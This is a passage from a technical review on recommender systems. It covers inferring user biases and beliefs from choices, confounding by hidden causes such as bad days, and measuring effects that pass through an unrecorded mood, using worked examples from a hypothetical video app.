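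Randomly varying which channels the app offers would not help, because the user and her twin would still perceive successes at the same rates and so respond to the changes in the same way. The app needs information about the payoffs themselves. Biechy and colleagues suggest that the pooled choices of many users in the same environment might provide it, leaving only a few ambiguous users to test individually. But environments do differ between users, as the usefulness of a crime channel does from street to street, and if they can differ without limit, a whole population of biased users has an unbiased twin population.

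Other work infers more from choices by assuming that a user's mistakes diminish over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who tries several genres of film before finding that she likes thrillers best. They first assume only that her average loss from imperfect choices shrinks to zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by treating her latest choice as her favourite. But the observer can't learn how she ranks the other genres, because a viewer who always picks thrillers may dislike everything else or like all genres equally.

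An observer can learn more if the user keeps choosing every genre some of the time, with probabilities that depend on how much she expects to like each one, and if those expectations converge on the truth. If he also knows how consistently she acts on her expectations, he can infer how much more she likes one genre than another from how often she chooses each. The user who settles on channel 1 breaks both assumptions, because she stops trying the other channels and so never finds out that channel 1 is the worst.

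### When the observer sees the payoffs

In another simulation by Biechy and colleagues, the observer also saw whether each choice had actually succeeded, and its estimate of the probability that the user was biased moved towards the correct answer. These outcomes are informative because channel 1 succeeds 20 per cent of the time for the biased user and 27 per cent for her twin. They also let an observer compare what the user does after a real success with what she does after a real failure.

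Psychologists usually know the payoffs people face in their experiments because they set them. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri and colleagues, 2017) reported that people learn more from outcomes that support their choice than from outcomes that contradict it. But a person who tends to repeat earlier choices can produce similar data. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) simulated people who learned equally from good and bad outcomes but preferred options they had chosen before. Fitting a model without a term for repetition to these data wrongly indicated a learning bias.

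Sugawara and Katahira then ran an online experiment with 143 people in each of two versions of a choice task. With the standard model, they found a bias in both versions, but it disappeared once they allowed for repetition over several past choices. When they reanalysed two older datasets, the bias remained in one but not the other. Seeing the payoffs removes the ambiguity about circumstances, but the analyst still needs the right model of how people learn and choose. A video app usually lacks even the payoffs. For example, it has no record of whether a warning about burglaries was useful on a user's street.

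### Forcing failures to reveal a bias

The second kind of bias that Biechy and colleagues study is a *confirmation bias*, which grows with the user's confidence. She always recognises a real success. If she expects a channel to pay off with probability *m*, she recognises a failure with probability at most

*C*(1 − *m*)^*p*

where *C* is positive and *p* is greater than 1. As *m* approaches 1, she stops noticing failures almost entirely.

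A user who mistakes failures for successes can get stuck, because each mistake increases her trust in the channel and makes her even less likely to notice the next failure. In a simulation with four options, 1,824 of 4,000 users with this bias got stuck on an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80 per cent of the time. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones through poor choices.

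Nobody has proved whether choices alone can reveal this kind of bias. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect it by making an option fail on purpose. Suppose a user trusts a channel as much as she would after five useful videos and one useless one, so she expects about 83 per cent of its videos to be useful. The app then makes her watch sixteen useless videos from it. If she is unbiased, she counts all sixteen as failures and her estimate drops to 23 per cent. That is below the other options in the simulation, which stood at 33 and 38 per cent, so she will probably leave. If she is strongly biased, she counts all sixteen as successes, her estimate rises to 95 per cent, and she stays.

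In simulations, about 16 forced failures were enough to classify 95 per cent of users correctly from their next choice. A gentler protocol lets the user choose freely and makes the channel fail only when she picks it. It needed 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced fewer than 10 failures on average because she soon chose something else. Both protocols took far fewer rounds than the theorem's worst-case bound for the forced version, which is 260.

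These results depend on a very strong bias. The simulations used *C* = 0.01 and *p* = 2, so the user initially recognises at most one failure in 3,600. For these starting beliefs and this error rate, the theorem covers only users who recognise fewer than about one failure in 400. In simulation, the tests still worked when users recognised failures much more often than that. But when *C* was 4 and users initially recognised one failure in nine, the gentler protocol did not reach the target within 600 rounds, while forced failures still reached it in about 24.

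All the users in these tests were simulated, so nobody knows how strong the bias is in the people an app would want to test. Biechy and colleagues also measured it in Qwen3-4B, a small language model playing the user. The model reported failures as successes at most 35 per cent of the time, a much weaker bias than in the main simulations. Testing people would also raise a problem that Sugawara and Katahira found. Someone who opens the same channel out of habit would also stay with it through sixteen failures, and the test would wrongly classify her as biased.

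The test can also fail completely for a static bias. If *v* is 0, the user sometimes misses a success but never imagines one. Suppose *u* is 0.5, so that every channel in her twin's environment succeeds half as often. Both recognise a forced failure as a failure, so they update their beliefs identically and remain indistinguishable. Forced successes would affect them differently, since the biased user would miss half of those successes, but the proposed protocols use only failures.

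If *v* is above 0, forced failures affect the two users differently. With *v* = 0.15, the biased user would see two or three of the sixteen failures as successes, while her twin would see all sixteen as failures. Biechy and colleagues list two open questions: which interventions would reliably identify this kind of bias, and whether choices alone can reveal a confirmation bias.

Biechy and colleagues also object to using their method on real users. Sixteen failures in a row would frustrate people, damage their trust or drive them away, and an annoyed user may leave a channel without changing her mind about it. Detecting a bias does not correct it, and a user who ignores the failures may have been right about the channel. They want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes, and would allow tests only in low-stakes settings where users have consented and can check the contrary evidence for themselves.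 In the video app, forcing failures could mean withholding burglary warnings from someone whose street has burglaries.

Small random disturbances may be a milder alternative in some systems. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, discusses experiments in which people steer a cursor with muscle signals while the software adapts to them. The recorded movements do not determine how users are adapting, because the software's changes also alter the situations they respond to. Waggoner proposes adding random variation, independent of the user's actions, to the software, but has not tested the idea.

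### Preferences and rationality

Biechy and colleagues assume that the user wants a useful video. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, don't assume that the person's goals are known, but their observer knows exactly how the world works and what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to infer the person's *reward function*, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and her *planner*, the process, including all her biases, that turns those values into behaviour.

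Any reward function is provably compatible with a user's behaviour if it is paired with the right planner, the process that turns rewards into choices. For example, a user who watches crime videos every evening may enjoy them and be good at choosing what she enjoys. She may instead hate them and always choose what she hates most, or have no feelings about them and follow a fixed routine. Each of these pairings predicts her behaviour perfectly in every situation, so watching her in new situations cannot rule any of them out.

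Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the second and third accounts, even if they seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A programmer can turn any account into a perverse one with only a few extra symbols, by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back. The fixed routine is even simpler, because every account has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and the routine contains almost nothing else.

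A realistic account would be longer because it has to include how much each of the user's biases affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim about length but do not prove it. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic account is short. Even without the claim about length, the reversed account is a serious problem because it is about as simple as the realistic one, and an assistant that acted on it would give the user what she wants least.

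People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what others want and how rationally they behave, and that an algorithm needs some as well. The Twitter example in the first section makes such an assumption when it treats "See less often" as a sign of dislike. This rules out the perverse user, who would press the button on the tweets she likes.

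### Inferring mistaken beliefs from actions

If an observer knows how the world works and what the user wants, the user's actions can reveal her mistaken beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study people who control a machine without fully understanding how it responds. They assume that a person acts almost optimally for the world as she imagines it, so an apparent blunder is evidence about what she expected to happen.

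Their algorithm starts with a guess about her beliefs and calculates how valuable each action would seem to someone with those beliefs and the known goal. It assigns higher probabilities to actions that would seem more valuable, using the same exponential rule that MTRec used for satisfaction. It then adjusts the guess to make her actual actions as probable as possible.

Observing a user on one task is not enough alone to infer what she expects her actions to do. If the goal is always the same, everything she does is consistent with her expecting every action to lead straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, or assume that she expects only things that could really happen. They also assume that her beliefs stay fixed during observation, which suits someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it awkward.

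In a test of the method, 12 people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The algorithm inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. A program then used this inference to work out where each player was trying to go and chose the thrusters that would take them there. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

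This is fairly good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that they were correct, because Reddy and colleagues had no direct record of what the players believed. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have made the game easier even if the inference was wrong. In a simulation, a competing method that had to learn beliefs and goals together did better than chance, but much worse than their method did when the goals were known. Reddy and colleagues connect this difficulty to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

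The video app could ask users to find something out, such as whether a road is closed, so that it knows their goal. If a user who wants a quick answer goes to channel 1 first, she probably expects it to have the answer. Repeating the exercise with school closures and bus times would show whether she trusts channel 1 only on roads or on other topics too. To learn how dangerous she thinks the city is, the app would need a task in which the best choice depends on the danger, such as picking a route home at night. It would also need to know how much extra walking she would accept to avoid a given risk. Without that, a long detour could mean that she greatly overestimates the danger, or that she judges it correctly and is very cautious.

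## Handling unobserved causes of both exposure and mood

A bad day can make a harmless feed look harmful, as the burglaries in the first section can. Suppose half of a user's days are bad, because of trouble at work or a poor night's sleep, and the app doesn't record which. She gets the crime-heavy feed on 80 per cent of bad days and 20 per cent of good ones. In the evening she is in a good mood on 30 per cent of bad days and 70 per cent of good days, whichever feed she had. To set aside the problem of measuring mood, suppose the logs record it correctly.

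Eighty per cent of the days with the heavy feed are bad, so the share with a good mood is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. With the ordinary feed, the share is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62. The feed caused none of this 24-point gap in the logs.

A bad day can lead to the heavy feed in two ways. The user may look for crime news when she feels low. The app may also react to signs of her state, such as late-night scrolling or a gloomy message, by choosing videos that held her attention on similar nights. In the second case the app creates the confounding, and its logs become more misleading as it gets better at detecting bad days.

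### Adjusting for what the app used

The app should be able to avoid the confounding it creates, because it can act only on information it has. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, drawing on their work at the advertising company Criteo.

Suppose the app reacts only to searches for crime news, which the user makes on seven eighths of bad days and one eighth of good ones. It shows the heavy feed on 90 per cent of days with a search and 10 per cent of the rest, so she still sees it on 80 per cent of bad days and 20 per cent of good ones. She is in a good mood on 35 per cent of days with a search and 65 per cent of days without one, whichever feed she sees. Comparing days with the same search record removes the gap in mood between the feeds, even though nobody knows which days were bad.

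The comparison needs some days on which she searched and still got the ordinary feed. If the app showed the heavy feed after every search, there would be no such days. Statisticians call this requirement *positivity*. Every feed must have some chance of appearing in every situation that the analyst adjusts for.

Merkov and colleagues show how easily a company can lose this advantage. In their simulation, a team personalises recommendations with two user features, then drops one to save engineering work. It trains the simpler model on the previous day's log, when the system still used both. The dropped feature is therefore a confounder, and the click rate falls when the team deploys the model. The click rate recovers a day later, because the newest log comes from the simpler system. If the team runs both versions side by side and trains them on a shared log, the drop lasts as long as the test.

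The argument covers what the app shows. What the user watches also depends on her choices, and a bad day can affect those choices without appearing in the logs.

### Randomising the feed

As in the burglary example, choosing the feed by coin toss removes the gap, and the user is in a good mood on 50 per cent of days in both groups. The coin can be biased, as long as the app records the probability of each choice. The analyst can then weight each day by one divided by that probability, so a day whose feed had a one-in-ten chance of appearing counts ten times. This is called *inverse propensity weighting*, where the propensity is the probability of the exposure. Many recommenders already make a small share of their choices at random to explore. However, rare choices get large weights, which makes the estimate noisy.

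The experiment establishes the average effect of the feed on mood but does not reveal the hidden state. The result would still be 50 per cent in both groups if there were no bad days and she had an even chance of a good mood every evening. It would also be the same if the heavy feed raised the chance of a good mood by 20 points on bad days and lowered it by 20 points on good ones.

The coin also randomises only what the app offers, since she may skip the videos. If the mood record comes from a survey, the feed may change who answers. Cheng, Guo and Liu (2022) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders* that randomising the exposure does not separate the routes by which it works, because the experimenter has not randomised the mediator.

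### Inferring a substitute for the hidden cause

Without an experiment, an analyst might try to infer the hidden cause from the many things a user watches. One crime video is weak evidence about her day. But if videos with little else in common tend to appear together in people's histories, something probably leads people to all of them. This is the idea behind the *deconfounder*, a method devised by Yixin Wang and David Blei. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *The Deconfounded Recommender*, apply it to film ratings in four steps:

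1. Model which films each user watched. User *u* has a list of tastes π_u, film *i* has a list of attributes λ_i, and the expected exposure is their product, π_u · λ_i. Given her tastes, watching one film is independent of watching another.
2. Use the fitted model to calculate the expected exposure â_ui for every user and film. This is the *substitute confounder*.
3. Fit a model of the ratings that includes it. For a film she watched, the predicted rating is θ_u · β_i + γ_u â_ui, where θ_u and β_i are the preferences and attributes that matter for ratings, and γ_u is the weight of the substitute.
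4. Predict her rating of every film she has not seen, and recommend the highest.

The paper's example is a film enthusiast who mostly watches westerns but has liked two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. A standard recommender gives the two dramas little weight. The deconfounded recommender gives them more, because she was unlikely to come across them.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets in which people had also rated randomly chosen items, so the test ratings were free of self-selection. For one standard ratings model, the mean squared error fell from 1.96 to 1.77 on songs and from 1.42 to 1.34 on coats. For new users in the coat data, however, the same model's error rose from 1.49 to 1.54.

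### Why the substitute may not be enough

The theory has attracted more criticism than the results. D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, shows that the effect can remain undetermined even if the exposures reveal everything about how the hidden cause is distributed. Suppose the analyst has learned from the user's viewing history that half her days are bad, and that 80 per cent of her heavy-feed days are. She also knows that the user is in a good mood on 38 per cent of heavy-feed days. Many explanations fit these facts, including these three:

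| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mood with heavy feed, bad days | 0.475 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| Good mood with heavy feed, good days | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Good mood across heavy-feed days | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Good mood if every day had the heavy feed | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

B is true in the example, but the data don't support it over the alternatives. The ordinary feed has a similar range, from 0.39 to 0.76. The effect of the heavy feed could therefore be anything from 52.5 points of harm to 22.5 points of benefit.

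D'Amour shows that collecting enough exposures to tell for certain whether each day was bad violates positivity. If a pattern of viewing proves that the day was bad, that pattern never occurs on a good day, so the data contain no information about what effect it would have on a good day. He proves that, without assumptions about the form of the link from the exposures and hidden cause to the outcome, the effect of the whole set of exposures is identified only when there was no confounding to remove.

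Wang and colleagues reply that their assumptions differ because they ask only how watching one film affects that film's rating. This restriction helps because hundreds of other films can reveal the hidden cause without settling whether the user watched this one. But for the video app, the question is how a whole feed of many videos affects mood.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) raise a different objection in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*. A variable that explains how exposures relate to each other need not explain how they relate to mood. Suppose a user watches each of two videos on half her days, independently of each other, and is in a good mood on exactly the days when she watches one but not both. Suppose also that her mood each day would have been the same whatever she watched. The two exposures are unrelated, so a model of the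 exposures would show no sign of a hidden cause. Yet together they predict her mood perfectly without affecting it.

In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020), Wang and Blei restate their assumptions and reply that such cases violate them. The variable that makes the exposures independent must, together with the recorded variables, account for all confounding, so any confounder that affects only one exposure must be recorded. The exposures must also determine that variable exactly. Ogburn and colleagues accept that the variable inferred from the exposures then captures the confounding, but they argue that the original theorems still fail because they rely on combinations of exposures and that variable that can't occur, such as a bad-day viewing pattern on a good day.

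Wang and Blei call the method "not a turnkey solution", and they had already listed some of its drawbacks in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019). The method increases the variance of the estimates, and they advise against using it when the exposures cause one another, as in a time series. That advice rules out most feeds, because watching one crime video tonight leads the app to offer another tomorrow.

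In *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020) question whether calculating the substitute helps. The substitute is calculated from the exposures, so a regression on all the exposures already includes the same information. They prove that this regression also approaches the right answer under the deconfounder's assumptions, which require each hidden cause to affect an unlimited number of exposures. When they repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers, neither method reliably beat the other.

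Grimmer and colleagues also re-examined a study of how actors affect film earnings. Both methods estimated that appearances by Stan Lee, the comics writer who is on screen in Marvel films for about 200 seconds in total, multiplied revenue more than eightfold and added $15.5 billion. A film's budget affects both its cast and its earnings, so the deconfounder should detect this kind of shared cause. Adjusting for the recorded budget gave far more reasonable estimates.

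### Using two proxies

An analyst who can't record the hidden cause may still have *proxies*, variables that depend on it and can stand in for it in the calculation. *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025) describes two kinds. A *negative control exposure* may be related to the exposure but has no effect of its own on the outcome. A *negative control outcome* may be related to the outcome, but the exposure does not affect it.

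In the video app, the first could be whether the user searched for crime news, and the second whether she opened the app before six in the morning, which happens more often after a bad night. Here the user's own choices also determine her exposure, so adjusting for searches alone would not be enough. Suppose she searches on 75 per cent of bad days and a third of good days, and opens the app early on 60 per cent of bad days and 20 per cent of good ones. The logs then contain these figures:

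| | Opened early | Good mood |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy feed, searched | 56% | 34% |
| Heavy feed, did not search | 44% | 46% |
| All days | 40% | |

On heavy-feed days when she did not search, she opens early 12 points less often than on heavy-feed days when she did, and her mood is good 12 points more often. Both differences arise only because fewer of those days are bad. Both rates change linearly with the share of bad days, so the analyst can extend the line without knowing that share. Across all days she opens early 40 per cent of the time, four points below the second row, so good mood should be four points above that row, at 50 per cent. This is the correct rate for the heavy feed, and the same calculation gives 50 per cent for the ordinary feed.

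The two proxies must be independent of each other given the kind of day and the feed, and both must vary with the kind of day. If there are more than two kinds of day, the proxies need more values too. According to Cheng and colleagues, the general result by Miao and colleagues requires two independent proxies that meet a "rank condition", meaning they carry enough separate information about the hidden cause.

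The analyst can check from the table that early opening varies with searching, but she has to assume that searching has no effect of its own on mood. If reading the search results lowered the chance of a good mood by just six points, the method would estimate that chance at 52 per cent for the heavy feed and 41 per cent for the ordinary one, an apparent improvement of 11 points from a feed that has no effect.

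*Multiple Causes* (2019) observes that some exposures can serve as proxies for the hidden cause when estimating the effects of others. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to fix the deconfounder. Its *identifiable deconfounder* needs only one outside proxy, such as a user's recent spending as a sign of her income, because her exposure history supplies the rest of the information. A neural network infers the hidden cause from the history and the proxy, a second model learns how that cause affects feedback, and the final prediction averages over the cause's possible values.

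Their guarantee has three main conditions beyond the usual ones, such as positivity. The proxy may affect feedback only through the hidden cause. The data must determine the hidden cause up to a one-to-one relabelling. And the proxy must vary enough to distinguish the hidden cause's effects.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on coat ratings, song ratings, and clicks in the short-video dataset KuaiRand, again with randomly chosen test items. The score below, NDCG@5, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the items people liked are at the top of the list.

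| Method | Coats | Songs | Short videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recommender | 0.552 | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| Original deconfounder | 0.551 | 0.568 | 0.375 |
| New method without the proxy | 0.526 | 0.641 | 0.407 |
| New method with the proxy | 0.574 | 0.646 | 0.409 |

The full method did best on all three datasets. But on songs and short videos, it kept more than 90% of its gain over the standard recommender without the proxy, so most of the improvement there probably came from the more flexible network. Only the coat data, with 290 users, showed a large benefit from the proxy. The features in such datasets also tend to be stable, like age or spending level. They could help with a hidden cause like income, but are less suited to one like a bad day, which needs a proxy that changes from day to day.

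### Asking how strong a hidden cause would have to be

*Sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the opening example, suppose that the user will be in a good mood on half her days and not on the other half, whatever she watches. If she gets the heavy feed on 38 per cent of the good-mood days and 62 per cent of the others, the logs will show the same 38 and 62 per cent as before, even though the feed has no effect.

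The odds of the heavy feed would then be 0.62/0.38, or 1.63 to 1, on one kind of day and 1 to 1.63 on the other. The overall odds are even, so a hidden cause that multiplies or divides them by 1.63 could explain the whole gap. If the logged moods had been good on 10 and 90 per cent of days, the factor would have to be 9.

These figures are minimums because they assume the hidden cause completely determines mood. A cause with less influence on mood needs more influence on the feed to produce the same gap. Bad days lower the chance of a good mood only from 70 to 30 per cent, so they have to change the odds of the heavy feed by a factor of 4.

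The analyst can't estimate the true factor from the data, so she has to argue for a limit on it. One guide is the size of the recorded influences. If the strongest recorded influence on the feed changes the odds by a factor of 1.2, an unrecorded influence that changes them by a factor of 1.63 would be surprising, though not impossible.

Recommenders can also use such a limit in training. The *Robust Deconfounder*, the starting point for *PUID* (Li, 2026), sets a single limit on how far hidden causes can shift the probability of any exposure, then trains the model to do as well as possible in the worst case within that limit. This caution can reduce performance. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a version of the method scored slightly below the standard recommender on all three datasets.

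Li objects that one limit can't suit everyone, since an app knows much more about some users than others. *PUID* sets a separate limit for each user and item, assuming that hidden causes matter little where recorded features already predict the exposure well. Li reports that it outperforms existing methods on three real datasets without using experimental data. However, poor prediction is weak evidence of confounding, because exposures chosen at random are also impossible to predict from recorded features, yet they have no confounding.

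### Choosing a method

If the app's developers can run experiments, they should randomise a share of its feeds, record the probability of each choice and measure mood in the same way for everyone. Even a small experiment can help show how much confounding affects estimates from a large log. If the estimated harm is 24 points from the log but zero, give or take five, from the experiment, the difference shows roughly how strong the confounding is. Analysts can use that difference to limit the confounding assumed in a sensitivity analysis of questions that the experiment was too small to answer.

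If the app can't experiment, the choice of method depends on how the exposure came about. Where the app chose the feed, kept all the inputs it used and sometimes made different choices from the same inputs, the analyst can adjust for those inputs. Where users' own choices affected the exposure, she needs two proxies for the hidden cause and a good argument that neither has a direct effect that the method rules out. She should still report how strong a remaining hidden cause would have to be to change the answer. Without credible proxies, she should report a range of possible effects, even if it includes both harm and benefit. The deconfounder is worth trying for predicting ratings of single items, where its predictions can be checked against ratings of randomly chosen items, but not for estimating how a whole feed affects someone's mood.

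## Measuring an effect that passes through a hidden state

Suppose the app assigns each user a new feed or the ordinary one by coin toss. Over the next two weeks, users with the new feed are active on 8 days on average, and users with the ordinary feed on 6. Because the assignment was random, the developers can attribute the two extra days to the new feed. They still don't know whether people come back more often because the feed puts them in a better mood or because every episode now ends on a cliffhanger.

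### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians separate the two routes by imagining a user who gets one feed together with the mood that the other feed would have given her. Let *Y*(*a*, *m*) be the number of days she would be active with feed *a* and mood *m*, and let *M*(*a*) be her mood with feed *a*, where 1 is the new feed and 0 the ordinary one. The total effect is the average of *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)). Subtracting and adding *Y*(1, *M*(0)) splits it into two parts:

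[*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))] + [*Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))]

The average of the left-hand bracket is the *natural indirect effect*, the effect of changing only the mood. The average of the right-hand bracket is the *natural direct effect*, the effect of changing only the feed. In the first section's example, the four clicks that came through belief were the natural indirect effect, and the other two were the natural direct effect.

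The word "natural" means that each user keeps the mood she would have had with the ordinary feed. An analyst could instead hold everyone at the same mood, which also gives a kind of direct effect. However, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) point out in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that this approach has no matching indirect effect, because it is unclear at what values to hold the other variables.

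The experiment supplies the averages of *Y*(1, *M*(1)) and *Y*(0, *M*(0)), which are 8 and 6. The missing quantity, *Y*(1, *M*(0)), describes an evening that no user ever has. If the app recorded mood, the *mediation formula* would give its average:

E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] = Σ_m E[*Y* | *A* = 1, *M* = *m*] P(*M* = *m* | *A* = 0)

The analyst averages activity in each mood among users with the new feed, then weights each average by how common that mood is among users with the ordinary feed.

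Even with a randomised feed, this formula holds only if mood and activity have no unrecorded common cause, such as a bad day that lowers both. The mood a user would have had with the ordinary feed must also carry no extra information about how active she would be with the new feed in a given mood. No experiment can test this *cross-world* assumption, because it compares the same user under two feeds on the same evening.

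*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) replaces the impossible evening with a trial that the app's developers could run. Suppose the new feed has funnier videos as well as cliffhangers, that humour affects activity only through mood, and that cliffhangers do not affect mood. A third group of users could get the cliffhangers without the humour. Their mood would be the same as on the ordinary feed, and all other influences on their activity would be the same as on the new one, so their average activity would be the missing quantity. The developers would still have to argue that the two changes affect activity through separate routes.

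### A better mood or a kinder answer

The logs don't contain mood, so suppose the app asks each user whether she feels good this evening. People in a good mood say yes with probability 0.8, and people in a low mood with probability 0.3. With the ordinary feed 45 per cent say yes, and with the new feed 60 per cent do. Two very different explanations fit these figures:

| | Ordinary feed | New feed, if mood changed | New feed, if reporting changed |
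|---|---|---|---|
| Share in a good mood | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Says yes in a good mood | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Says yes in a low mood | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Says yes overall | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the feed doesn't affect how users report their mood, the share of users in a good mood has doubled. If the feed instead makes everyone 15 percentage points more likely to say yes, perhaps because the last video was cheerful, nobody's mood has changed and the indirect effect is zero.

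As with the star ratings in the first section, the coin toss does not help choose between them, because the feed can affect an answer directly as well as through mood. Any method for measuring the indirect effect has to assume something about how the feed affects the answers.

### Two proxies for a hidden mediator

*Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators* (Ghassami, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows that two proxies, *W* and *Z*, can stand in for the unrecorded mediator. This is similar to using proxies for a hidden confounder, as in the previous section, but the conditions are different. Here *W* is the survey answer (in the first section's table, it was the messages), and *Z* records whether the user's messages that evening sounded cheerful.

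The survey answer may depend on mood, but among users in the same mood it must be independent of both the feed and the messages. Among users with the same mood and feed, the messages must be independent of later activity. The feed may still affect the messages directly, and answering the survey may affect later activity.

Suppose the users with the new feed look like this:

| Messages | Share of users | Says yes | Mean active days |
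|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 50% | 70% | 9 |
| Not cheerful | 50% | 50% | 7 |

The analyst looks for a score *h* for each survey answer, such that the average score in each row equals the mean number of active days:

0.7 *h*(yes) + 0.3 *h*(no) = 9

0.5 *h*(yes) + 0.5 *h*(no) = 7

The solution is *h*(yes) = 12 and *h*(no) = 2. Ghassami and colleagues call *h* a *bridge function*. Its scores exaggerate the difference between the two answers because the answers are often wrong, and the exaggeration corrects for those errors. A score of 12 is therefore not a prediction that users who say yes are active on 12 days.

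The two rows mix people in good and low moods in different proportions, so a score that matches mean activity in both rows must also match it within each mood. The survey probabilities given earlier confirm this. The average score is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 days in a good mood and 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5 days in a low mood. The analyst found the scores without knowing either probability.

She can now apply the scores to users with the ordinary feed, of whom 45 per cent say yes:

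0.45 × 12 + 0.55 × 2 = 6.5

This is the average of *Y*(1, *M*(0)). The indirect effect is 8 − 6.5 = 1.5 active days, and the direct effect is the remaining 0.5. The main theorem in the paper gives the general version:

E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] = Σ_w *h*(*w*) P(*W* = *w* | *A* = 0)

If the app also records characteristics that affect the feed, mood or activity, the analyst does the calculation within each group of similar users and averages the results.

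An analyst who treated the survey answer as the user's mood would get a much smaller indirect effect. If answering has no effect of its own on activity, users with the new feed who say yes are active on 9 days and those who say no on 6.5. Multiplying this difference by the 15-point rise in positive answers gives 0.375 days, a quarter of the true indirect effect. She would count the other 1.125 days as part of the direct effect, so the total would not reveal her mistake.

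#### What the proxies have to satisfy

The method fails if the feed changes how people report their mood, because the survey answer then depends on the feed even among users in the same mood. Suppose the table's last column is the true one, and half of the users with cheerful messages and a tenth of the others are in a good mood. The yes rates are still 70 and 50 per cent. If the average user is active on 11.5 days in a good mood and 6.5 in a low one, the mean active days are still 9 and 7. Every figure in the calculation is the same, so the analyst still gets an indirect effect of 1.5 days, although the true effect is zero.

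The condition on the messages is also doubtful in the video app. People's messages depend on their beliefs as well as their mood. Someone who thinks the city is dangerous may write gloomier messages and also open the app more often to check for news, which links messages to activity by a path that does not pass through mood. Ghassami and colleagues allow the mediator to have several components, so the analyst could treat belief and mood together as one hidden mediator and estimate the effect that passes through either of them.

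The proxies must also vary enough with the mediator, a requirement known as *completeness*. The calculation above divides by the 20-point difference in yes rates between the two rows. If cheerful messages were unrelated to mood, the rows would be identical mixes and the equations would have no unique solution. If the messages varied only slightly with mood, the scores would be very sensitive to sampling error. With three levels of mood, two kinds of message would not be enough.

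Weights can give the same answer as scores. Ghassami and colleagues define a second bridge function that reweights the users with the new feed so that their moods match those of users with the ordinary feed. In the example, the weights are −0.5 for users with cheerful messages and 2.5 for the rest, which again gives 0.5 × (−0.5) × 9 + 0.5 × 2.5 × 7 = 6.5. Their recommended estimator combines the scores and the weights. If the app has randomised the feed with known probabilities, this estimator approaches the right answer even if the analyst has misspecified one of the two.

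Their tests used only simulated data that satisfied the assumptions. With one mediator and 8,000 users, the average 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.19 wide. When they gave the mediator and each proxy two components and raised the number of recorded characteristics from one to five, the interval was about seven times as wide, at 1.37. Measuring the effect through mood and belief together may therefore take far more data than through mood alone.

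### Bounds from a single proxy

An analyst may have a survey answer but no second proxy. Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables*, show that she can still narrow the indirect effect to a range. She divides the probability of each answer with the ordinary feed by its probability with the new feed. For "yes" this is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, and for "no" it is 0.55/0.40 = 1.375. Multiplying mean activity with the new feed by the smallest and largest ratios gives the limits:

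8 × 0.75 = 6 ≤ E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] ≤ 8 × 1.375 = 11

The indirect effect is therefore between 8 − 11 = −3 and 8 − 6 = 2 days. This range contains the true value of 1.5, but it also contains zero. A range calculated this way always contains zero, because the probabilities of the answers sum to one with either feed, so one ratio is at most 1 and another is at least 1. These limits can rule out a large indirect effect, but they cannot show that any indirect effect exists.

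If positive answers rose only from 45 to 47 per cent, the same formula would limit the indirect effect to about a third of a day in either direction. That result would not by itself show that the effect is small, because a survey question that had nothing to do with mood would also produce nearly equal answers under the two feeds.

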